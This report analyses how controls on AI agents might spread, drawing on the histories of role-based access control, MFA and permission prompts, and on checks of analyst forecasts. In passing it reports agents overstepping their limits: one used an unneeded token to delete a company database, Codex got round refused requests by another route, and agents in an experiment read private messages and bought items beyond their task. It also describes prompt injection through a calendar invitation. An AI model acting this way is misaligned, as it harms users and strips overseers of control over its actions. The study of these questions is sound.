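Sorting agents by risk would reduce the queue. According to Markovic, Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, asks whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live and whether a person must stay involved. The bank has decided in advance which controls apply to each combination of answers. If seven of the ten new agents each month were low-risk and could use a standard set of controls, the team would have only three to review and could keep up.

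Companies also need to name someone who has to act, because otherwise each department can reasonably assume that another is checking. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent should answer for its results, while the security chief should control what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. He says financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

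If a company sets an expiry date when it first gives an agent access, as Microsoft's access packages allow, somebody has to ask for the access to continue. This gives the company a reason to review the permissions while the agent is still useful.

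## How fast role-based access control and multi-factor authentication spread

Companies had to limit what employees could do in software long before they had agents, and two of the controls they adopted have usage figures that go back years. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job role, such as bank teller, and gives employees the role. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from the user's phone. Role-based access control took about eight years to spread from 10% to 40% of employees at large American organisations. MFA made the same rise among Microsoft's business users in about four years, mostly after Microsoft began switching it on for them.

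### Roles, from 1992 to 2010

Suppose a bank has 40 tellers. Without roles, an administrator has to add each new teller by name to a list for every system and remember to remove the ones who leave. With roles, the administrator decides once what a teller may do, so if the bank stops letting tellers waive fees, one change covers all 40.

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn of NIST, the US standards institute, published the first formal model of role-based access control in 1992. According to Route Fifty (2011), three companies announced products based on the model in 1997 and 1998, and Ferraiolo recalled "some miserable results early on". The model became the basis of an American national standard in 2004.

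O'Connor and Loomis (2010) estimated the spread of role-based access control for NIST in *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*. They counted employees who got at least some of their permissions through roles, but only in organisations with more than 500 employees in industries that rely on IT.

| Year | Employees with at least some role-based permissions |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.5% |
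| 2000 | 9.2% |
| 2001 | 10.0% |
| 2002 | 10.7% |
| 2004 | 12.6% |
| 2006 | 23.0% |
| 2008 | 30.6% |
| 2009 | 40.5% |
| 2010 | 50.5% (projected) |

The figures in this series are less precise than their decimal places imply. For 1995, the study's text gives "just under 4%" but its table gives 2.5%. Most of the later data come from a survey in the summer of 2010, which asked managers at more than 150 firms to recall their use of roles as far back as 1999. The survey asked about only every second year, so O'Connor and Loomis filled in the odd years from 2001 on with the midpoint of the two neighbouring years. The 2009 figure is therefore halfway between the 2008 figure and a projection for the end of 2010, so the estimated date when roles passed 40% depends partly on what managers expected in the months after the survey.

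The growth doesn't follow a smooth S-curve either. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the implied logistic growth rate, r, was about 0.09 per year from 2000 to 2004, 0.28 from 2004 to 2008 and 0.42 from 2008 to the projected 2010 figure. A curve fitted in 2004 would have predicted that roles would take about 20 more years to reach 50%, but they took about six.

Route Fifty links the acceleration to the 2004 standard, which gave buyers and sellers an agreed definition. O'Connor and Loomis also point to the roles that vendors were building into common software and to regulation such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made public companies certify their internal controls. These all happened within a few years of one another, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Built-in roles clearly helped, though, since 78% of the organisations using roles used ones that came with their applications.

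### The cost of defining a role

Companies introducing role-based access control spent more on staff time than on software. O'Connor and Loomis put the average cost at $241 per employee, or about $2.4 million for a company with 10,000 employees. About $202 of the $241 was for the time that IT staff and managers spent working out who needed access to what. The work took about 18 months on average.

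The same study estimates that a financial company of that size saved about $1.4 million a year, mostly because it could review its access rules faster. At that rate, the company would recover its costs after about 20 months of full use. Many organisations still held off because the project competed with others for staff and money, and because their older systems couldn't divide permissions finely enough. One manager said that few of their hundreds of applications supported roles.

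Some jobs also didn't suit roles. An employee who does a bit of everything needs either a role so broad that it limits very little or a role of their own, which saves no work. One organisation had created so many roles that maintaining them had become a burden.

Estimates of how widely role-based access control had spread depend heavily on the definition of adoption. In 2010, 56% of organisations used roles as the main control on their human-resources systems, but only 20% did so for web services. For health records the figure was 34%, although a 2009 industry survey had found that 76% of healthcare organisations used roles. Including organisations that used roles as a secondary control removes much of that gap. Of the 48% that relied mainly on lists of named people, 60% also used roles, which brings the total to about 63%.

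In 2002, RTI, where O'Connor and Loomis worked, had also forecast the spread of role-based access control, using expert opinion and an S-curve. For the industries that both studies covered, the forecast was that about 0.9 million employees would have their access managed through roles in 2001 and 9.1 million in 2006. The later study's estimates were 3.4 million and 7.8 million. The forecast was only about 15% too high for 2006, but its 2001 figure was about a quarter of the later estimate, so it predicted much faster growth than happened.

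### Users, administrators and organisations

Microsoft's data on its Entra sign-in system is the longest series on MFA adoption. In 2017, 0.7% of Entra's monthly users had MFA, counting MFA from any provider. Microsoft made MFA free for every customer in 2018, and a year later the share was 1.8%.

Microsoft wrote that multi-factor authentication would take another 50 years to reach everyone at the rate it was spreading. But a linear projection gives about 90 years, even if the whole rise of 1.1 percentage points came in a single year. If the share had kept multiplying by the same factor each year, it would have reached 100% in a little over four years. Neither happened, and two early data points could not have shown which projection would be closer.

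Okta, a workplace sign-in company, publishes figures for its own customers and counts administrators separately. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2023* (Okta, 2023) gives the figures for January 2023, and the 2024 edition (Okta, 2024) gives those for January 2024. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) excludes regulated customers from its 2025 figures, so the last rise among users may partly reflect the change of method.

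| Date | Microsoft's business users | Okta's workforce users | Okta's administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.7% | | |
| About 2019 | 1.8% | | |
| September 2022 | 26.6% | | |
| December 2022 to January 2023 | 28% | 64% | 90% |
| November 2023 | 37% | | |
| January to February 2024 | 38% | 66% | 91% |
| January 2025 | | 70% | |
| August 2025 | | | 100% |

The 28% figure, from Microsoft (2023), is the share of users with any MFA session that month. Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts* gives the figures for September 2022 and February 2024, and expresses doubt that Microsoft measured both the same way.

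In early 2024, MFA use was much higher among Okta's customers than among Microsoft's. A company that pays for a specialist sign-in service probably cares more about sign-in security than one that gets Entra as part of a larger Microsoft subscription. Estimates of MFA use across businesses would therefore differ widely depending on which company's customers they were based on.

Press reports also mix up users and organisations. Microsoft put MFA adoption at 22% for 2021. The Record's *Microsoft says MFA adoption remains low, only 22% among enterprise customers* reported this as a share of customers, while VentureBeat's *Microsoft dangerous mismatch in security battle due to slow MFA adoption* reported it as a share of identities, meaning user accounts. In 2024, ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* applied a figure of 41% to enterprise customers, while Practical 365's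 *Digital Defense Month* applied it to those customers' users.

The share of companies that use MFA can be much higher than the share of people who do. If ten companies each have 100 employees, and only the two administrators at each company use MFA, then 100% of the companies use it but only 2% of the people do. Microsoft's figures of 22% and 41% are probably shares of users, because both fit its series for users.

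### When the vendor decides

MFA use among Microsoft's business customers stayed low while each customer had to choose it. In 2019 Microsoft began turning MFA on by default for new customer organisations, and more than 80% of them left it on. In 2022 it began doing the same for existing customers that had never changed their security settings, and over 94% of those left it on. By November 2023 these defaults accounted for more than half of all MFA use in Entra.

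The defaults caused only part of the rise. The share went from 1.8% to over 25% during a period that included the pandemic, when millions of people started signing in from home. Okta's *New report reveals trends in secure sign-in* (2023) describes a jump among its own users in early 2020, which Microsoft's defaults don't explain. The 94% figure also probably makes the policy look more effective than it was, since Microsoft started with smaller, simpler organisations that had shown no interest in the settings. The figure is still strong evidence that customers rarely undo a default of this kind.

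In 2013, Microsoft gave each consumer account 60 days to add a second factor and then blocked sign-ins until the user did. Ten years later, every account older than 60 days had one. Microsoft asked for the second factor only when a sign-in looked suspicious, so having one didn't mean using it daily. Account hacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention rose by over 5%, although some teams at Microsoft had expected users to hate the rule.

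Google had encouraged people to use two-step verification for years before it began enrolling them automatically in 2021. In October, Fortune (2021) reported that Google planned to enrol 150 million accounts by the end of December. In February 2022, Kim (2022) announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had passed that number and had also required two-step verification for more than 2 million YouTube creators. Google did not say what share of all its users had two-step verification before or after. Kim mentions billions of users, and 150 million would be 7.5% of 2 billion, so the change was very fast but reached only a small part of Google's users.

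Kim also reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among the people enrolled. 9to5Google adds that the decrease is relative to people who weren't enrolled. If so, some of the difference could come from which accounts Google picked.

Okta's administrators are the clearest example of a requirement raising MFA adoption. The share using MFA rose from 90% to 91% in the year to January 2024. Okta then made MFA mandatory for access to its administrator console during 2024, and by August 2025 the share was 100%. Requirements are good at reaching the last few people, who are the least likely to respond to encouragement.

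Salesforce began requiring MFA in 2022, and Snowflake, which stores companies' data, tightened its own MFA rules after attackers broke into customers' accounts in 2024. Both cases fit the same pattern of vendors taking the decision away from customers, but without usage figures from before and after the changes, they don't show how fast MFA spread.

Requirements can still take a long time to take full effect. In August 2024, Microsoft announced that it would require MFA to manage Azure, its cloud platform. Enforcement began on the main administration websites in October 2024, according to Technology Record's *How Microsoft is helping to deliver a secure future*. It reached all customers there by March 2025, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft now enforces MFA on Azure Portal sign-ins for all tenants*. For command-line tools and other ways of automating work, Microsoft's *Azure Information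 Protection* (2025), a notice to administrators, set a start date of 1 October 2025 and let customers postpone until July 2026, 23 months after the announcement.

Adapting automation to multi-factor authentication probably took longer because nobody is there to type in a code when a script signs in with an ordinary employee account. Microsoft advised customers to move such scripts to identities made for software, and each company had to find and change them itself.

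### From 10% to 40%

| What counts as having the control | Passed 10% | Passed 40% | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some permissions through a role, employees of large US organisations | 2001 | 2009 | About 8 |
| Any MFA, Microsoft's business users | About 2020 | 2024 | About 4 |
| Phishing-resistant MFA, Okta's workforce users | 2024 | Not by January 2025 | Unknown |

The MFA row is approximate. Microsoft's share was 1.8% in about 2019 and 22% in 2021, and it could have passed 10% at any time in between, so the figure could be anywhere from about three to five years. The last row counts only methods that a fake sign-in page can't capture, such as a hardware key. Liu found that use of these methods grew from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year.

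Multi-factor authentication (MFA) appears to have spread from 10% to 40% adoption twice as fast as role-based access control (RBAC), but the two took nearly the same time to go from 25% to 40%, a little over two years each. RBAC was slower overall mainly because it stayed near 10% from 2000 to 2004, whereas MFA passed through that range very quickly, helped by defaults and the pandemic.

Counting from an earlier date also changes the estimated speed of adoption. Role-based access control took 17 years to reach 40% after NIST published its model, and MFA took about seven after Microsoft measured it at 0.7%. Adoption can get close to 100% among an organisation's own staff. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA protected 99.97% of user-device combinations inside the company. Microsoft can require this of its employees, so the figure is a poor guide to adoption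 among its customers.

### How well the comparison fits agents

Some agent controls, such as sandboxes and automated reviewers, resemble MFA in that they work in much the same way for every customer. A vendor can turn them on by default without knowing anything about a customer's business, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reviewer in August 2026. Microsoft's experience suggests that most customers would leave such a default on, so how fast these controls spread should depend mostly on when vendors turn them on.

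Per-customer permissions are more like roles, because each customer has to work out its own limits. That kind of work made up most of the cost of roles, and customers still have to do it when the agent is sold through the cloud.

Role-based access control is probably harder to apply to agents than it was to employees. A bank knew what its tellers did before it wrote a role for them, whereas a coding agent might fix a test and then move a database. Many of the agent's permissions, such as running any Python program, are also very broad. A teller with too much access usually has no reason to use it and could be fired for doing so, but the agent at PocketOS found a token it didn't need and used it to delete the company's database.

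Software can record everything agents do, which gives them one advantage over the tellers. By 2010 companies were already selling tools that worked out roles from existing patterns of access, and Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions similarly tries to find excessive permissions for agents. Such tools could save much of the 18 months that roles typically took. But a record of what an agent has used doesn't establish what it should be allowed to use. If an agent has been reading payroll files for no good reason, a tool that learns from its history might well treat that access as necessary.

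Approval prompts for agents could also be delayed, as MFA was for Azure automation, because a prompt can stop an unattended agent in the same way that MFA stops a script. Vendors can turn on the prompts in a day, but customers may then need a year or more to rebuild the automation that this breaks, and they will ask for postponements in the meantime.

A more basic difference is that vendors wanted MFA use to rise, whereas agent vendors have commercial reasons to reduce approval prompts. Microsoft's defaults only added checks, but a new default for agents can also remove one. The history of MFA is good evidence that controls can spread much faster through vendors' defaults than through customers' choices, but it gives no reason to expect vendors to choose strict defaults.

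Defaults did not get MFA to everyone either. Microsoft's share was still only 41% in 2024, five years after the first default, and SC Media described use among Okta's customers as flattening at about 65%. Microsoft's defaults went mostly to new or small customers. Larger ones often had their own exceptions and settings, so in November 2023 Microsoft announced separate policies for them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft-Managed Conditional Access Policies Coming to Eligible Tenants* (2023) explains that only customers with the right licences received these policies. Customers had 90 days to change the policies or turn them off before they took effect. Liu also found that the largest organisations used MFA least. If agents follow the same pattern, a ten-person firm will get a new default long before a bank that has thousands of agents and an IT department that has already chosen its own settings.

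## What permission prompts on Windows and phones taught, and how agents compare

An agent's approval prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task, while multi-factor authentication mostly interrupts them when they sign in. The closest precedents for agent prompts are the permission prompts on Windows computers and Android phones. Windows users approved about nine in ten prompts, and Microsoft responded by asking less often and approving more actions automatically. Claude Code did the same in 2026. Android did the opposite, replacing a single list of permissions at installation with requests during use.

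### Windows Vista's prompts

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista in 2007. Until then, most home users had worked in an administrator account, so any program they ran, including a virus, could change the whole system. With UAC, programs started with ordinary rights even in an administrator's account. When a program needed more rights, for instance to install software, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve or cancel. Users with a standard account needed an administrator's password to approve the request.

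Fathi's *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post by the Microsoft vice president for core Windows development, gives the company's data on the prompts:

| Measure | Early Vista | After Service Pack 1, or by August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

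People approved a slightly larger share of prompts as the prompts became rarer. As with Claude Code, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a lab study, which is better evidence, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts that named the file's origin, 83% could explain it, so the design caused much of the problem. But people who can explain a prompt might still approve a dangerous one.

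The prompts had one benefit even when nobody read them. Developers disliked having their software trigger warnings, and many rewrote it to work without administrator rights. This helps explain the 78% fall in the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts.

### Why Windows 7 asked less

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, from January 2009, describes four settings for Windows 7, ranging from a prompt for every system change, as in Vista, to no prompts. By default, Windows would no longer prompt users when they changed Windows settings, but would still prompt them when other software requested administrator rights.

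Microsoft had compared this default with Vista's setting in a trial, giving each to half the users. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 15% of sessions with Vista's setting had more than two prompts, compared with 4% with the new one, which is good evidence that the new default annoyed people less. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection, but this is weak evidence that the new default was equally safe, because DeVaan gives no group sizes and infections are rare enough for a trial to miss a real difference. If each group had 500 people, for example, 10 infections in one and 15 in the other could easily be chance.

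*Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, by Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich, explains that a program qualified for automatic approval if it had the digital signature used for Windows itself, was in a folder that ordinary users couldn't change, and met some further conditions. Microsoft excluded the command prompt because developers could have used it to run any script with administrator rights. Anthropic similarly designed auto mode to ignore rules that allow every Python command.

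Users also asked to add their own programs to the automatic list. Microsoft refused because this would have given developers less reason to fix software that requested rights it didn't need. Claude Code, by contrast, lets users write their own rules for automatic approval.

In the test version of Windows 7, software that was already running could turn UAC off without the user noticing. Microsoft at first defended the design, but then announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* (February 2009) that changing the UAC setting would itself require approval.

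Microsoft didn't present UAC as a reliable defence against malware that was already running. According to DeVaan, the most effective protection was to work in a standard account, which limits what software can reach however many prompts the user approves. Willison gives similar advice about coding agents.

Malware could exploit automatic approval to gain administrator rights, which Microsoft gives as a reason for removing it from Administrator protection, a newer Windows 11 feature. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* explains that users must authorise every administrative action, normally through Windows Hello (sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN). This is stricter than Vista's system, whose default Microsoft had relaxed seventeen years earlier. But the feature is off by default, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026).

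### Android's list at installation

In early versions of Android, a user who pressed "Download" saw a list of all the permissions the app requested, such as access to contacts or text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android didn't show the list again while the app was in use.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read Android's permission lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a lab find and install apps on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the lab group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed.

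The online survey also asked each person what each of three permission warnings would let an app do, and only 3% answered all three correctly. This was a strict test, since someone with a 31% chance of getting each question right would get all three right only 3% of the time. In the lab, however, 20% could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

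In 2015, Android 6.0 began asking for sensitive permissions while the app was running, which gives the user context that a list at installation doesn't. If a map app asks for the phone's location just after the user taps "find me", the reason is obvious. The user can also refuse location and still keep the app.

Windows suggests a pattern in which frequent prompts lead users to approve them out of habit, and the vendor then asks less often and automates more decisions. Claude Code fits this pattern closely. Android doesn't, because users ignored a single permission list that they saw only once per app, and Google responded by asking more often. People can therefore stop reading prompts either because they see too many or because a request comes when they have no way to judge it.

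### Five commercial agents in early summer 2026

For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in late May and early June. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents a folder of files. They then tried each permission setting and checked whether withdrawing access worked.

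| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Asked about every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional automated review for all tools in a session |
| Claude chatbot | Sometimes approved an action itself when the user had chosen "Needs approval" |
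| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Asked for access to folders, but old sessions kept that access and the app had no way to withdraw it |

They concluded that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, either prompting the user frequently or relying on an automated reviewer that the user can barely see or control. The Claude chatbot did both. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July. A draft does little harm because the user can delete it, but the setting still didn't work as its name implies. The only stricter option was to block the tool completely.

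Of the 21 proposed systems, twelve enforced permissions predictably, through fixed code or the user's own decisions. But only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did. None fully combined predictable enforcement, little work for the user, and formally defined rules.

After the tests, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Its users probably see fewer prompts now, so the criticism of hidden automated review applies to more people. But "barely control" is too strong for Claude Code, because users can write deny rules that apply before the automated review and can lift many of the review's blocks by giving specific permission.

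### What users say and what they approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

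The 48% probably overstates how carefully people read, because it is self-reported. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The survey is more useful for learning what makes people pay attention. Over three-quarters said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% with unexpected requests. Vendors could keep prompts for those actions and let the agent read ordinary files without asking.

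Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. This is a problem for phased autonomy, because a company that lets an agent act alone after staff have approved its last 500 requests may be relying on approvals that nobody thought about. Checking the agent's finished work would provide better evidence.

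*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent's task required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. Examples include buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

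Participants used one of three approaches. Some approved every action. Others had a model that allowed some actions and passed the rest to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Approach | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions | Overreach blocked |
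|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Model review | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 40% |

The rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. People who chose "never" weren't asked, so those who were asked may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the 40% in the table also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked.

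Yan at first assigned participants at random but later recruited more people only for the rules group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap between rules and model review wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the overreach was also welcome, since 88% of people who were asked about every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

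The model reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions but could not block them, and users approved 46% of what it flagged as overreach. If it had blocked everything it flagged, as the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex can, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions the task required. This shows that a good reviewer can lose much of its value when users make the final decision, though 18 scripted actions are too few to reliably estimate how well such a reviewer works.

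### Where the comparison with apps fails

Phone apps request permissions from a fixed list. Android 2.2 had 134, and developers had to declare which ones their app used before anyone installed it. An agent chooses its actions as it works, and a coding agent can write a command that nobody has run before. Users therefore can't approve each action in advance, and a broad permission such as "run shell commands" covers nearly everything the computer can do.

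Windows 7 could approve its own components automatically because Microsoft had written them and could check their signatures. An automated reviewer for an agent has to judge an unfamiliar command from its text and the surrounding conversation. Microsoft also excluded programs like the shell, a coding agent's main tool, from automatic approval. The history of Windows therefore supports the claim that people approve prompts out of habit more strongly than the claim that a model can safely decide for them.

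Even a simple rule such as "never delete anything" is harder to enforce on an agent than on a phone app. A phone's operating system controls the camera directly, so it can block an app from using it. An agent may use tools from many companies, and the permission system has to work out what each tool does. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by reading their descriptions. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, even though no one had written a misleading description.

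Prompt injection can also change what an agent does, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they read. If a calendar invitation contains an instruction to send someone's contacts elsewhere, an agent with access to them might follow it, which an ordinary calendar app normally wouldn't. A user could sensibly give an agent access to email and find it following a stranger's instructions a day later, with no change to its software or permissions.

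Refusing a request is also less final with an agent than with a phone app. An app that is denied the phone's location can't simply write new code to get it another way. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An agent may be right to look for another way if the user objected only to the command, but not if the user objected to the result. A prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny" doesn't let the user say which.

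## What published forecasts say and how far they can be checked

Most published forecasts about AI agents come from Gartner, IDC and Forrester, which sell research and advice to companies' IT departments. These firms state numbers and dates confidently, but few of their forecasts are worded precisely enough to score.

### What the research firms predict

Gartner has published the most forecasts. In June 2025 it predicted a sizeable market for guardian agents, its term for AI that supervises other AI and can block its actions (Gartner, 2025). Two weeks later it predicted that companies would cancel many of their agent projects (Gartner, 2025), and in August it predicted that agents would spread quickly through business software (Gartner, 2025). It published its forecast about demoting agents in May 2026 and one about how attackers will break into agents that August (Gartner, 2026). IDC (2025)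 and IDC's later *FutureScape 2027* both predicted penalties for companies that control their agents badly. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast a single event.

| Published | Forecaster | What it expects | Deadline | Basis given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gartner | Guardian agents make up at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets | 2030 | None for the figure |
| June 2025 | Gartner | Companies cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | End of 2027 | Rising costs, unclear value, weak risk controls |
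| August 2025 | Gartner | 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | End of 2026 | A starting figure of under 5% |
| October 2025 | IDC | Up to 20% of G1000 companies face lawsuits, large fines and dismissals of technology chiefs over poorly controlled agents | 2030 | None for the figure |
| Undated | Forrester | An agent deployment causes a public breach and leads to dismissals | 2026 | Earlier breaches involving generative AI |
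| May 2026 | Gartner | 40% of enterprises demote or decommission autonomous agents after incidents | "By 2027" | None for the figure |
| August 2026 | Gartner | Over half of successful attacks on agents exploit weak access controls and prompt injection | 2029 | None for the figure |
| Undated | IDC | G2000 companies with no kill switch on live agents pay 25% more for liability insurance and get twice as many material audit findings | 2028 | None for the figure |

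(G1000 and G2000 are IDC's names for groups of the world's largest companies.)

None of these forecasts includes a probability. The 40% in Gartner's demotion forecast is a share of enterprises, so readers can't tell whether Gartner considers the outcome nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. The firms may explain their reasoning in the reports they sell, but only their clients can check those reports.

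Some wording also makes a forecast very hard to get wrong. IDC's "up to 20%" would be correct even if the true share were 1%. In its forecast about attacks, Gartner doesn't make clear whether an attack has to use both weaknesses to count or only one. If 30% of attacks exploited weak access controls, 30% used prompt injection and 10% did both, the total would be 50% if either were enough but 10% if both were required. Gartner also gives no current figure, so the forecast could already have been true when published.

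### Will 40% of enterprises demote their agents?

Gartner's May forecast is the closest to phased autonomy, since demotion means moving an agent down the autonomy ladder. Its deadline is the easiest part to interpret. "By 2027" could mean 1 January 2027, seven months after the announcement, or 31 December 2027, nineteen months after it. The later date is more likely, because in its August 2025 forecast Gartner wrote "by 2026" in the headline and "by the end of 2026" in the text.

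It is hard to tell whether Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or retire an agent refers to all enterprises or only to those that use agents. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports a survey in which only 17% of organisations had deployed agents and over 60% expected to within two years. If 60% of enterprises have agents by the end of 2027, two-thirds of those would have to demote or retire one under the first reading, compared with 40% of them, or 24% of all enterprises, under the second.

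Highly autonomous agents are rarer still. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, while 75% were piloting or deploying agents of some kind or had already done so. A company can't demote an agent it never allowed to act alone, so the forecast can come true only if autonomous agents spread very quickly and then fail at a large share of the companies that adopt them.

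Gartner also doesn't say whether one demoted agent is enough. This could determine whether the forecast comes true, because large companies will have so many agents. Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That adds up to about 75 million agents across 500 companies, a total made more plausible by Microsoft's statement that its customers registered more than 50 million in about six months of 2026. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an incident that leads to its demotion. A company with 20 agents would have about a 2% chance of demoting at least one in a year, and a company with 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The forecast could therefore come true because companies have more agents, even if each agent is as reliable as before.

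Gartner counts only demotions due to governance gaps that companies discover after an incident in live use. Suppose an insurer's agent pays 30 claims twice, and the insurer makes it ask for approval from then on. That demotion should count, but not if the insurer had found the fault in testing. If the insurer instead replaced the agent with a newer product a month later, only the insurer would know whether the double payments were the reason.

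Companies rarely announce that they have demoted an agent, so checking the forecast would require asking them. Gartner is the most likely to do so, and it would then be scoring its own forecast using its own definitions. In Illumio's October survey, 70% of respondents had let AI take over decisions that needed human approval a year earlier. This is some evidence of a general move toward more autonomy, but a company can give most of its agents more autonomy and still demote others. Gartner seems to expect both. Less than eight weeks before the demotion forecast, Gartner (2026) predicted that over half of enterprises would stop paying for AI that only assists people by 2028, and that agents would take over approval-heavy work first.

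The forecast will probably come true if one agent is enough, only companies with autonomous agents count, and the deadline is the end of 2027. It will almost certainly fail if it covers all enterprises and the deadline is 1 January 2027. Gartner could reasonably defend either interpretation, so the forecast isn't much use to a company deciding how much autonomy to give its agents.

### The forecast due this month

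Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. It doesn't seem to have published a measurement of that share. The nearest evidence is its figure that 17% of organisations have agents, but this is a count of customers rather than products. Most enterprise applications could include an agent even if few of their customers have switched it on.

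The announcement first gives the forecast as 40% and later as "up to 40%". If the true figure turns out to be 12%, the first version is badly wrong but the second is still correct.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with one Gartner made two months earlier, that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August, Gartner predicted a higher share about two years sooner. It may have meant something stricter by "agentic AI" than by "task-specific agents", but it didn't explain the difference.

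The result here would probably also depend on how an agent is defined. In June 2025 Gartner criticized vendors for "agent washing", or renaming chatbots and older automation tools as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were real. Counting every product advertised with an agent could easily give a figure above 40%, while trying each product and counting only those that could finish a task on their own might give a much lower one. A fair test would take a list of business applications fixed in August 2025, pick 200 at random and try them. If the true share were 40%, the sample's figure would usually be within seven percentage points of that. The tester would still have to decide whether to weight applications by their number of users.

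Another Gartner forecast due this month is easier to check because the data are public. Gartner expected coding agents to make 20% of public commits, or saved changes to code, by the end of 2026. Lee (2026), in *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술* ("Gartner's ten technology trends for 2027: four are for managing AI agents"), compares this forecast with data from an outside tracker, which found signs of an agent in 19.4% of public pull requests in August.

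Lee rightly doesn't count this as a hit, because a pull request can contain any number of commits. Agents would account for about 11% of the commits in those pull requests if theirs had two commits each and people's had four, and about 32% if those numbers were swapped. The tracker also misses agents that leave no label. Still, the forecast is at least roughly the right size, and anyone with access to the public records could determine in January whether it was correct.

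### An older forecast, about zero trust

A similar forecast from January 2023 is now due. Gartner (2023) predicted that 10% of large enterprises would have a "mature and measurable" zero-trust programme by 2026, up from less than 1%. Under zero-trust security, a company identifies every user and device and gives each only the access it needs, instead of trusting everything inside its network.

Two months later, Gartner (2023) repeated the forecast but added that the programme must also be "comprehensive", which could change the result. If 24 of 200 large companies had mature, measurable programmes, but only 12 of those programmes covered the whole company, the January forecast would be correct, at 12%, and the March one would be wrong, at 6%.

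Neither announcement gives a test for "mature", so the forecast can't be scored from its published wording. Asking companies wouldn't resolve this, because security chiefs are unlikely to describe zero-trust programmes they have spent years on as immature. An assessor would need a published checklist and access to each company's systems.

The forecast can at least be compared with how fast earlier controls spread. For role-based access control, the logistic growth rate, r, never got above about 0.4 per year. For multi-factor authentication among Microsoft's business users it was about 1.4 between 2019 and 2021, when Microsoft was switching it on by default. The forecasts imply these rates, assuming a ceiling of 100%:

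| Forecast | Rise | Implied r per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large enterprises with mature zero trust (Gartner) | 1% to 10%, January 2023 to end of 2026 | 0.6 |
| Enterprises running most processes "AI-first" (IDC) | 13% to 60%, 2026 to 2029 | 0.8 |
| Applications with agentic AI (Gartner) | 1% to 33%, 2024 to 2028 | 1.0 |
| Organisations with agents, by their own plans (Gartner) | 17% to 60%, two years | 1.0 |
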